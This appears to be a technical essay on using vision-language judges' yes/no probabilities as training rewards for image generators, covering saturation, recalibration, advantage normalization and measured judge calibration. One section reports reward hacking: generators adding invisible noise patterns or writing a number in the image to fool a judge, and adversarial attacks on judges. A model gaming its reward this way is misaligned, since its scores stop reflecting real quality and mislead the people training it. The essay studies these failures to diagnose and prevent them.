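Suppose a small change to the picture raises $d$ by 0.1. If $p$ was 0.5, it rises by about 0.025. If $p$ was 0.999, the same change in the judge's raw scores raises it by only about 0.0001, an effect called saturation.

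Rounding can turn a small gradient into zero. Large networks often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. This format rounds 0.999 to 1, so computing $1-p$ from the stored value gives 0. With 32-bit numbers, this happens only once $d$ passes about 17. Computing $1-p$ directly as $\sigma(-d)$ avoids the problem.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an image classifier whose gradients vanished in this way. The paper studies adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image until a classifier gets it wrong. The attack followed the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class, but nearly every entry of that gradient was zero, and the attack failed. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and made the attack far more effective,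 without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

### Confident mistakes

Several training methods use log-probabilities as rewards, including *Diffusion-DRF*, *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) and *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). For a yes/no question, this scales the gradient by $1-p$, the probability the judge gives that the picture fails the check. If the judge is right, this is sensible, because pictures that fail get most of the gradient and pictures that pass get almost none.

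It works badly when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge gives the four-apple picture a yes-probability of 0.999 for "Does the image show three apples?" and gives 0.001 to another picture that does show three. The four-apple picture gets a factor of 0.001, so it contributes almost nothing to the update. The correct picture gets a factor of 0.999, so the update pushes it hard towards something else that the judge would accept. With $p$ as the reward, both factors are about 0.001, so neither picture contributes much to the update. With $d$ as the reward, both factors are 1.

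All three factors are positive, so a larger factor doesn't reverse the gradient's direction. Following the gradient always raises the score, which for the four-apple picture means raising the judge's confidence in its wrong answer. The fourth apple disappears only if removing it raises $d$. When the expected answer is "No", the reward is $\ln(1-p)$ and its gradient is $-p\,\nabla_x d$, so the same problem appears with the signs reversed.

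How much of a problem the small factor is depends on the judge's calibration. If the judge is calibrated, it is wrong about one in a thousand of the pictures it scores at 0.999, and a factor of 0.001 matches that error rate. If it is wrong about 9% of them, the factor is about ninety times too small.

### What a temperature changes

A temperature $T$, which researchers fit on labelled judgments, replaces $p$ with $p_T = \sigma(d/T)$. The gradient of the log-probability becomes

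$$\nabla_x \ln p_T = \frac{1-p_T}{T}\,\nabla_x d.$$

With $T=3$, a logit difference of 6.91 shrinks to 2.30 and the yes-probability falls from 0.999 to 0.909. The factor for the four-apple picture rises from 0.001 to 0.091/3, or about 0.030. For the correct picture, which the judge scored at 0.001, the factor falls from 0.999 to 0.303. The push on the correct picture therefore drops from 999 times the push on the four-apple picture to ten times.

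But with one question and one picture, recalibration cannot change the direction of the gradient. Let $f$ be any smooth increasing function of $d$. Then

$$\nabla_x f(d) = f'(d)\,\nabla_x d,$$

and $f'(d)$ is a single positive number for the whole picture. If the largest entries of $\nabla_x d$ lie on the tablecloth and not on the apples, they still lie on the tablecloth afterwards, in the same proportions. Recalibration can make such a judge's probabilities honest without giving the generator any better idea of what to fix.

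A recalibration method that sorts scores into bins and gives every score in a bin the same probability removes the gradient, because its derivative is zero inside each bin. Temperature scaling can change the gradient's direction if a second network chooses the temperature $T$ from the picture $x$. The gradient of $d/T$ then gains a second term, $-d\,\nabla_x T/T^2$, which depends on the second network's gradient and is only as good as that network.

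An accurate score doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient either. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ran a human-preference model for images in both bfloat16 and 32-bit precision. The scores differed by only about 0.003, but the gradients differed by 76 degrees on average, where 90 degrees would make them orthogonal.

### Several questions at once

Recalibration does change the direction when the reward combines several questions. If the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities $\ln p_i$, its gradient is

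$$\nabla_x R = \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla_x d_i,$$

and the factors decide how the separate directions mix. Take two questions with yes-probabilities of 0.999 and 0.6. Their factors are 0.001 and 0.4, so the second counts 400 times as much. With $T=3$ the factors are 0.030 and 0.155, and the ratio falls to about 5. If the two gradients are equally long and at right angles, the raw sum lies within 0.2 degrees of the second question's gradient, and the temperature swings it 11 degrees towards the first.

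Whether this helps depends on which answers were wrong. If the 0.999 was a false "yes", the mistake now gets a share of the update. If it was correct, the temperature has shifted part of the update to a check that the picture already passes. The second case applies to the four-apple picture with separate questions, where the judge gave 0.99 for apples, 0.97 for red, 0.98 for the table and 0.10 for the count, and was right about all four. The table shows the count question's share of the total of the four factors, first for those scores and then for a judge that gives the count 0.001.

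| Reward | Count at 0.10 | Count at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $p$ | 61% | 2% |
| Mean of $\ln p$ | 94% | 94% |
| Mean of $\ln p$ with $T=3$ | 52% | 59% |
| Mean of $d$ | 25% | 25% |

The arithmetic mean of probabilities, one of the two forms of Soft-TIFA, puts almost no weight on a check once the judge is sure that the picture fails it. The geometric mean has the same shares as the mean of $\ln p$ because it is the exponential of that mean. A temperature of 3 reduces the weight on the one check that the picture fails. These shares cover only the factors that multiply $\nabla_x d_i$. A question whose $\nabla_x d_i$ is longer than the others also has more influence, and no readout in the table corrects for that.

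The same arithmetic applies to different pictures in a training batch, since the generator's weights receive the sum of all their gradients. Using a single temperature for all questions also assumes the judge is equally overconfident about all of them. If it is well calibrated on colours and overconfident on counts, a separate temperature for each type of question would bring the factors closer to the real error rates.

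### Full-vocabulary readouts

So far "Yes" and "No" have been the only possible answers. A readout over the full vocabulary adds a second direction to the gradient, even with a single question. Let $m_Y$ and $m_N$ be the full-vocabulary probabilities of "yes" and "no", and let $s = m_Y + m_N$. Since $m_Y = p\,s$,

$$\nabla_x \ln m_Y = (1-p)\,\nabla_x d + (1-s)\,\nabla_x e, \qquad e = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

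The first part is the familiar yes/no part. The second, the phrasing part, raises the probability that the answer begins with "yes" or "no" instead of another word such as "The". For the judge that gave 0.70 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.20 to everything else, $p$ is 0.875 and $s$ is 0.80. The factor is 0.125 for the yes/no part and 0.20 for the phrasing part, so some of the update may go into changing how the judge begins its answer.

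An increasing function of $m_Y$ still cannot change the direction of this gradient, but a temperature inside the softmax can, because it divides every logit in the vocabulary and so changes their relative weights in the gradient. Suppose the remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over twenty words. With $T=3$, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.70 to 0.16, and the total probability of the twenty other words rises from 0.20 to 0.76. A temperature fitted to the two-answer probability can therefore do harm in a full-vocabulary readout.

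In *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs*, Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two readouts while training an image editor on a judge's gradient. They asked the judge whether the edit had worked and whether the rest of the picture was unchanged. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the editor scored 6.10 out of 10 with probabilities normalized over "Yes" and "No", and 5.89 with probabilities normalized over the full vocabulary. The result fits the derivation, but the gap is small and the experiment doesn't show that the phrasing term caused it.

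Longer reference answers add more terms. *Diffusion-DRF* sums log-probabilities over a "Yes" or "No" and a written explanation of up to 512 tokens, so the yes/no decision is one term among possibly hundreds.

### What the optimizer undoes

The lengths in the first table would carry over directly to the generator if each update were proportional to the gradient. Most training runs use an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which *Dual-Process Image Generation* uses, or its variant AdamW, which *Diffusion-DRF* uses. For each weight of the generator, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to

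$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

If saturation multiplies every gradient by 0.001, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink by that factor and the update stays the same, as long as $\sqrt{v}$ remains well above the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Switching from $\ln p$ to $d$ would therefore change little if every picture and question had the same yes-probability throughout training.

Adam rescales only the total gradient of a batch, so it cannot restore the contribution of a question whose gradient was scaled by 0.001 when another's was scaled by 0.4. It is also slow to adapt when the judge saturates partway through a run, because with the usual settings its running average of squared gradients, $v$, covers about a thousand steps. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for fifty steps and 0.01 for the next fifty. At step 100, Adam's update is only about 2% of its earlier size. *Dual-Process Image Generation*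 trains for at most 100 steps, far fewer than $v$ averages over.

The gradient's length also matters when the judge's reward is only one term of the training objective. Kumari and colleagues add a second term that keeps the edited images realistic. As the judge saturates, its share of the combined gradient shrinks and the realism term dominates. Adam rescales the combined gradient without changing each term's share.

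### Group-relative advantages

A nonlinear readout distorts group-relative training in another way. *ViRA* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantage unchanged, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels both changes. Dividing $d$ by a temperature therefore has no effect when $d$ is the reward, but passing it through a sigmoid does, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

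Take four pictures with logit differences of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their yes-probabilities are 0.881, 0.982, 0.998 and 0.9997, with a mean of 0.965. These are the advantages:

| Reward | $d=2$ | $d=4$ | $d=6$ | $d=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | −1.72 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| $\ln p$ | −1.72 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| $p$ with $T=3$ | −1.51 | −0.25 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| $d$ | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

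With $p$ as the reward, the second picture's 0.982 is above the group's mean, so training makes pictures like it more likely, whereas with $d$ it falls below the mean and training makes them less likely. Recalibrating with $T=3$ causes the same reversal, even though the reward is still a probability. The ranking of the four pictures is the same in every row, so a test of ranking would not detect any difference between these rewards.

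Which sign is correct depends on the judge's calibration and the aim. If the probabilities are calibrated and the aim is to produce as many correct pictures as possible, $p$ is the natural reward. Going from 0.881 to 0.982 is then a real gain and going from 0.998 to 0.9997 hardly matters, although each step adds 2 to $d$. If the judge is overconfident, the last three pictures have nearly equal $p$ but their true probabilities may differ more, so a recalibrated probability is the better choice.

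Saturation also has a different effect here than in backpropagation. If the four logit differences are now 6, 7, 8 and 9, the yes-probabilities span only 0.0023, but dividing by their standard deviation, 0.0009, gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The update is as large as before, even if the remaining score differences are mostly noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this the "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking. When a reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, normalization magnifies the gaps and the generator learns to exploit them.

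Saturation stalls training when the advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains video generators with a reward model that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. It subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and clips the advantages to a fixed range for stability. When the reward was the sigmoid of the model's output, the advantages shrank to almost nothing and training effectively stopped. Training continued when the reward was the raw logit.

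With several questions, the readout can also change which picture wins. Suppose picture A has logit differences of 6 for the count and 1 for the table, and picture B has 3 and 2. The logit differences sum to 7 for A and 5 for B, so A gets the positive advantage. But the yes-probabilities sum to 1.73 for A and 1.83 for B, which gives B the advantage instead. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves a related result, that rescaling the individual rewards in a sum can reverse the preference between two outputs. To prevent this, it normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

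Adding rewards together gives the generator only one number per image, whereas the gradient of the sum includes a direction for each reward. Lin, Ren and colleagues trained an image generator on the sum of CLIPScore and two preference scores, none of which comes from yes/no questions. All five of their standard runs with group-relative advantages ended with a CLIPScore below the starting value of 0.289. The two runs that used the gradient of the full reward reached 0.322 and 0.317 and also raised both other scores. In a group-relative run that gave CLIPScore eight times the weight of each other score, CLIPScore rose to 0.302, but the other two stopped improving.

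### Raising the score without improving the picture

A judge gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the picture. Turning four apples into three is a large change, because thousands of neighbouring pixels have to change from apple to table together. The gradient at the current picture may not point toward that change, because much smaller changes raise the score.

Those small changes add up over the whole picture. If each colour value moves by at most $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises $d$, the total change is approximately

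$$\Delta d \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Suppose a picture has 1.8 million colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average size of the derivative is 0.001. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file, then $\Delta d$ is about 7, enough to raise a yes-probability from 0.03 to 0.97 with no visible change to the picture. This is a linear estimate with an assumed derivative, and a real judge's response will curve, but adversarial attacks depend on the same effect.

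The readout can do little about this, because recalibration multiplies the useful and the useless parts of $\nabla_x d$ by the same factor. Recalibration can even help an attack. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that badly miscalibrated text classifiers looked robust because their gradients were hidden, and that correcting the temperature made the attacks succeed again. Croce and Hein's division of the logits worked for the same reason. Saturation may therefore sometimes protect a generator. Once an image really has three apples and $p$ is 0.999, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero, while a logit reward keeps its full gradient even though there may be little left to gain except by adding invisible patterns.

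Using gradients to change an image so that it maximizes a standard classifier's score for some class usually gives a grainy version of the original image (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*). The same can happen with vision-language models. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports an attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that *Diffusion-DRF* uses as its judge. By changing the image, the attack brought the model's teacher-forced loss on a fixed three-token caption close to zero, so the model gave the caption nearly all the probability. But when the model then described the image freely, its description was almost the same as before the attack and didn't match the caption.

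Training a generator is less direct than editing pixels. The gradient has to pass through the decoder and the denoising steps, which block patterns that the generator cannot produce. Enough of them get through to cause trouble, as researchers have found with several differentiable rewards:

| Work | What the training followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) | Gradient of a model that rates aesthetic quality | The generator lost diversity and collapsed onto one kind of high-reward image |
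| *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) | Gradient of ImageReward | The reward rose quickly, and images became over-detailed, with high-frequency noise |
| *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) | Gradients of differentiable rewards | Drastic artifacts raised the reward, while the score on GenEval, a separate test of prompt following, fell from 0.73 to 0.62 for a four-step generator |
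| Kumari and colleagues | Gradient of a vision-language judge, with no realism term | Pictures became unrealistic and training diverged; the benchmark score was 1.93, against 6.10 with the realism term |

Only the last row involves a judge that answers questions; the other three concern reward models that output a single score. The last row is also the clearest case, because the same judge's gradient was useful when a second term kept the images close to realistic ones.

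Generators can also exploit a judge without its gradient. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a generator learned from a vision-language model's scores alone on prompts asking for a certain number of animals. It learned to fool the judge by writing the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. Unlike the high-frequency noise, this trick is easy to see.

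Changing where the gradient points requires changing the judge. Kaur and colleagues note that maximizing a class score gives images that resemble the class when the network was trained to withstand adversarial attacks, and they found the same for classifiers made robust by averaging over random noise. *CLIPAG* (2023) extends this to CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, by training it on attacked images paired with their correct texts. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. It argues that a fully robust reward model for human preferences would require too much labelled data and too large a model. It instead takes gradients from a version of the existing reward model made more robust by small perturbations of its input and weights.

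## Measured calibration and attempts to improve it

A yes-probability of 0.999 does little harm in training if the judge is wrong about only one in a thousand of the pictures that get it. Only labelled data can show how often the judge is wrong. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three vision-language judges with human scores on 5,717 items in 14 categories, from charts and maths problems to web pages and photographs. Each item has an image, a question, a model's answer and one person's score for that answer, from 1 to 5. Most of the items therefore involve scoring text about an image, but one category, DiffusionDB, involves scoring AI-generated images. The judge writes an analysis and then its own score, and Kumar and colleagues read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 at the position of the score.

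| | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4 (15B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score has probability above 0.99 | 25.6% | 43.0% | 83.0% |
| Top score has probability above 0.999 | 6.6% | 16.9% | 77.4% |
| Same score as the human | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Within one point of the human | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Mean width of 90% interval | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.85 |

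If a judge puts more than 0.99 probability on one score, that score should match the human's almost every time. Gemini matched 32.1% of all human scores. Even if every match fell among the 83% of judgments above 0.99, only 39% of those judgments would have matched the human's. The same calculation for Phi-4 gives at most 80%. Some mismatches are probably differences of opinion, since only one person scored each item, but a calibrated judge would account for them by spreading its probability over several scores.

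The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look, because people gave most answers a 3, 4 or 5. A judge that ignored the image and always answered 4 would match the human score 31% of the time and come within one point 76% of the time, about as often as the three real judges. Unlike theirs, however, its scores would not correlate with human scores.

### Intervals instead of single scores

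Conformal prediction turns a judge's output into a range that contains the human score with a chosen frequency, here 90%. The simplest version needs a rule that predicts the human score and some labelled items on which to measure its errors. For example, if the 18th smallest of 19 absolute errors is 1.6 and the rule predicts 3.2 for a new item, the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.8. As long as the new item comes from the same source as the 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original errors is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

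Kumar and colleagues mainly use a more flexible version called R2CCP. A small neural network takes the log-probabilities of the five digits and predicts a distribution over 41 points along the scale. For each labelled item, the error is the negative log of the probability the network gives to the human score. The interval for a new item covers the points whose error is below a threshold set from the sorted errors, as before. They use half of the 5,717 items for fitting and half for testing, and average the results over ten random splits.

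Gemini has the most extreme probabilities but gets the narrowest intervals. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the network, which learns how each pattern of log-probabilities relates to the labels, so the method doesn't have to treat the probabilities as accurate. For example, Gemini might give a score of 5 a probability of 0.995 on two items, with most of the remainder on 4 for one item and on 1 for the other. The network can learn to predict a wider interval for the second item. Gemini's scores also have the highest correlation with the human scores, and this simpler explanation may be enough.

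An average width of 2.85 is still large on a scale from 1 to 5, where the widest possible interval is 4. A fixed interval from 2 to 5, set without using the judge's output, has a width of 3 and contains 89% of the human scores, so the judges' outputs narrow the range very little. When Kumar and colleagues widened the intervals to whole scores, 68.8% of them were more than three points wide and therefore covered the full scale.

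The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over all items. With LLaVA-Critic, the intervals contained the human score for only 53% of the answers that people had scored 1, which matters when a judge is used to catch failures.

### Good ranking with poor scores

All three judges score bad answers too high and excellent ones too low, so their average scores bunch towards the middle. LLaVA-Critic scored answers that humans rated 1 too high by 1.73 points, Phi-4 by 1.98 and Gemini by 0.89. They scored answers that humans rated 5 too low by 0.74, 1.04 and 0.87 points, respectively. Some of this is unavoidable, because judges can only err upwards on a 1 and downwards on a 5.

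The models distribute their scores differently, which the averages don't show. Phi-4 favours one score near the middle. It gave a score of 4 to 34% of the answers that people scored 1 and to 57% of those they scored 5. Gemini mostly gives extreme scores. Among the answers that people scored 3, it gave a score of 3 to only 12% and a score of 1 or 5 to 48%. A correction that stretched all scores away from the middle would suit Phi-4 but make Gemini worse.

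A judge can rank answers fairly well while its scores remain unreliable. LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on questions about charts (0.51), but its intervals there were wide (3.08). In a category based on Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.16, but the intervals were narrower (2.38). Ranking requires only that better answers get higher scores, whereas the width of an interval also depends on how far each score is from the human one.

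The spread of the human scores probably contributes to this pattern. If people give nearly every answer in a category a 3 or a 4, there is little ranking to recover, so the correlation is low even though a narrow interval is easy to find. Interval width therefore depends on the spread of the human scores as well as on the quality of the judge. On DiffusionDB, the category with AI-generated images, LLaVA-Critic did badly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.09 and a width of 3.41. It scored those items 1.23 points too high on average.

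LLaVA-Critic's intervals were much narrower on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with average scores from at least three people each. Their mean width was 0.68, compared with 3.05 on the main data, and the model's correlation was 0.91. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner labels and a better-defined task, but their comparison cannot separate the two. The mix of captions also helps. LLaVA-Critic matched the human score for 99.6% of the captions scored 1 but for at most 64% at any other score. Its overall match rate was 80.9%, so at least 47% of the captions must have had a score of 1. Despite the clean labels, Phi-4's intervals had a width of 3.60 on a sample of 924 Polaris captions.

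### Newer models and yes/no answers

Recent models are overconfident too, at least when they state their confidence in words. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,953 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of them with images. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299. The models rated their own answers, so the result may not carry over to judging another system's images.

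Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked eight open models questions about medical images. They took 20 answers per question and used the agreement among them as the confidence. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also serves as a judge of generated images, had a mean confidence of 0.943 and an accuracy of 0.605. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more accurate, at 0.651, but its mean confidence was 0.954, so most of the gap between confidence and accuracy remained.

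When nearly all confidences are close to 1, ECE roughly equals mean confidence minus accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, that difference is 0.338 and the ECE is 0.340. A lower ECE may then reflect only higher accuracy. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how vision-language models identify objects in conversation, ECE and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.96. But models with similar accuracy can have very different ECEs. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) measured stated confidence on CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes. The smaller of two Qwen3-VL models had an accuracy of 0.920 and an ECE of 0.025, while the larger had an accuracy of 0.910 and an ECE of 0.332.

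Token probabilities are not reliably better calibrated than stated confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports a case in which InternVL2.5-4B had an ECE of 0.009 with token probabilities and 0.076 with stated confidence. For GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence was better calibrated. Its ECE stayed below 0.20, while token probabilities had ECEs of 0.44 and 0.49 on two benchmarks.

Calibration errors can also favour one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes/no questions about dialogues between two people who have different maps. When the model saw both maps, its ECE was 0.094 on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and 0.403 on those whose correct answer was "No". Splitting the data by the correct answer exaggerates such gaps, because even a calibrated judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 is wrong every time the correct answer is "No". But the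 gap was much smaller when the model saw only the text, with ECEs of 0.263 and 0.235, so showing it the maps pushed it towards "Yes".

### Temperature, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Conformal intervals leave the judge's probabilities as they are, while recalibration replaces them. For a yes/no judge, the simplest method is to divide the logit difference $d$ by a temperature $T$, as before. Platt scaling multiplies $d$ by a number $a$ and adds a shift $b$:

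$$ p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

Researchers choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to minimize the log loss on labelled judgments. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift $b$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), so it has only one number to fit, and a few labels can be enough.

The best temperature for a real model can be large. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the best temperatures for language models that moderate text ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A yes-probability of 0.999 becomes 0.93 at $T=2.7$ and 0.68 at $T=9$.

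Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 0.5. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) makes this point about the Yes/No logits of text models, where rescaling makes a wrong answer less confident but does not correct it. Judge B from the ten apple pictures gives 0.95 to the six pictures with three apples and 0.85 to the four without. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 2.8, which changes these probabilities to 0.74 and 0.65. The log loss falls from 0.79 to 0.60, but the four wrong pictures still get probabilities above 0.5, and the ECE with ten bins rises from 0.37 to 0.41. Platt scaling can correct this judge because it also shifts the logits, which a judge biased towards "Yes" needs. With $a=5$ and $b=-11.7$, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05.

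Isotonic regression replaces the sigmoid with a step function that never decreases. Suppose five pictures have yes-probabilities of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and the correct answers are no, yes, no, yes and yes, or 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The step function can follow any rising curve, but with so few labels it produces overconfident probabilities of 0 and 1. Its flat steps also have zero gradient.

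This table shows the ECE before and after each method in four studies, where they report it:

| Study and task | Before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues: stated confidence of seven recent models | 0.299 | – | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Byun and colleagues: medical images, closed questions | 0.243 | – | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Byun and colleagues: medical images, open questions | 0.419 | – | 0.042 | 0.035 |
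| *When to Act*: predicting a person's next action from video | about 0.4 | 0.071 | – | 0.039 |
| *Rewarding DINO*: which of two robot states is better | – | 0.043 | – | 0.001 |

Isotonic regression has the lowest ECE in every row, but none of these tasks involves judging generated images or videos. The medical study comes closest because it uses general vision-language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though its questions concern real scans and the models rate their own answers. *When to Act* (2026) uses a small network that classifies actions. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) is even less similar. Its model, trained for robot control, takes two camera views and a written goal and returns one number instead of answering questions. The difference between the numbers for two states is converted into a probability that one state is better. The simulator provides the true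 reward, so any number of pairs can be labeled correctly, which suits a flexible method like isotonic regression much better than a few dozen human judgments would.

The corrected figures also depend on the type of bin. Byun and colleagues used equal-width bins to get 0.038 and 0.042. With bins that each hold the same number of judgments, the average error after Platt scaling was 0.109 for closed questions and 0.100 for open ones. The correction worked by either measure, but the size of the remaining error is uncertain.

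Recalibrating scores can also lose detail at the top of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of language models that scored too strictly, which was corrected by fitting isotonic regression to 300 expert scores. The correction removed the average offset, but it raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range.

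### Better prompts, added information and training

In the medical study, changing the prompt improved calibration much less than Platt scaling did. Byun and colleagues asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, warned it of a penalty for wrong answers, and asked for its confidence in a separate step, but none of these helped consistently. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each lowered the ECE on open questions from 0.419 to 0.356, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042.

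The effect of written reasoning varies by model. Ramos and colleagues found that it pushed Qwen3.5-27B's probabilities towards 0 and 1, but Kumar and colleagues found the reverse for LLaVA-Critic. When they asked it to analyse the image before scoring, the share of scores above 0.99 fell from 51.4% to 25.6%, but its exact agreement with people did not improve (33.9% without the analysis, 32.2% with it).

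Temperature and Platt scaling leave the ranking unchanged, so they cannot help a judge that ranks poorly. In Hayes and colleagues' test, stated confidence after Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.034 but an AUC of only 0.610. Their own method, a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, had a worse ECE of 0.107 but an AUC of 0.863. Its Brier score, which reflects both calibration and ranking, was also better, at 0.164 against 0.232 for the scaled confidence. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore select the scaled confidence, the less useful of the two.

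Improving the ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues add a second input to Platt scaling:

$$p = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + k)$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $a$, $b$ and $k$ are fitted numbers, and $h$ estimates whether the answer really depends on the image. $h$ is calculated by comparing ten answers to the original image with ten answers to a slightly altered copy. The formula raised the AUC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models. It worked well on open questions but unevenly on closed ones, which are more like a judge's yes/no checks. On closed questions, replacing $h$ with the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits worked better, by 0.150 in AUC for Qwen3-VL-8B. The logits therefore contain information about correctness that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

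Xiao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model's stated confidence along with its answers. The reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The model gives separate confidences for its perception of the image and its reasoning, and another reward term ties the perception confidence to how strongly the model's description depends on the image. Over 13 benchmarks, the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and its AUC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Both this training and fine-tuning the yes-probability on pairs of images that people have compared change the judge's weights, so either could also change the direction of the judge gradient.

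### Averaging over wordings

Researchers who cannot access a judge's weights can ask it the same question in several ways and average the probabilities. If a judge compares two images and gives the first a probability of 0.99 under seven wordings and 0.02 under three, the average is 0.70. Disagreement between wordings thus lowers the confidence, without any need for labels. Because $-\ln p$ is a convex function, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average log loss of the separate wordings. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the judge makes under every wording.

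Slyman and colleagues compared wordings for GPT-4o on 14,400 pairs from HPSv2, a set of human preferences between images generated from the same prompt. This task is much closer to judging generators than the medical and robot tasks are. The wordings came from a pool of 100, some of which gave the judge the role of a photographer or a graphic designer.

The weighted average described earlier, a Bayesian prompt ensemble (BPE), gives each wording $a$ a weight $w_a$. The weights add up to 1 and maximize

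$$\sum_a w_a L_a - \sum_a w_a \ln w_a,$$

where $L_a$ is the total log-probability that the judge gives to the correct answers on the labelled pairs when it uses wording $a$. The first term favours wordings that did well, and the second favours even weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_a \propto e^{L_a}$. Since $L_a$ is a total, small differences between wordings add up. If two wordings average −0.5 and −0.7 per pair, their totals over 20 pairs are −10 and −14, and the better one gets 98% of the weight.

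Slyman and colleagues' own method, multimodal mixture-of-Bayesian prompt ensembles (MMB), lets the weights depend on the image. It first sorts unlabelled images into clusters by visual similarity. A new image $x$ belongs to each cluster $z$ to a degree $p(z \mid x)$, which is higher the closer the image is to the cluster's centre. Each cluster has its own weights, and the final probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_a w_{za}\, p(y \mid x, a).$$

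In one run with 64 clusters and 200 labelled pairs, a wording that cast the judge as a landscape artist got the highest weight for images of fields and skies. The table shows results for 10 wordings and 20 labelled pairs. The last column comes from a separate test on pairs where neither image should be preferred, so the ideal confidence is 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence without a true preference |
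|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.271 | 0.839 |
| Best single wording | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.831 |
| Plain average | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.656 |
| BPE | 81.0% | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.715 |
| MMB | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.705 |

Much of MMB's improvement over a random wording comes from avoiding bad wordings. Picking the best wording on 20 labelled pairs raises accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and halves the ECE. MMB lowers the ECE by a further 0.036 and raises accuracy by another 0.8 points. With 20 wordings and 50 labelled pairs, its ECE falls to 0.076.

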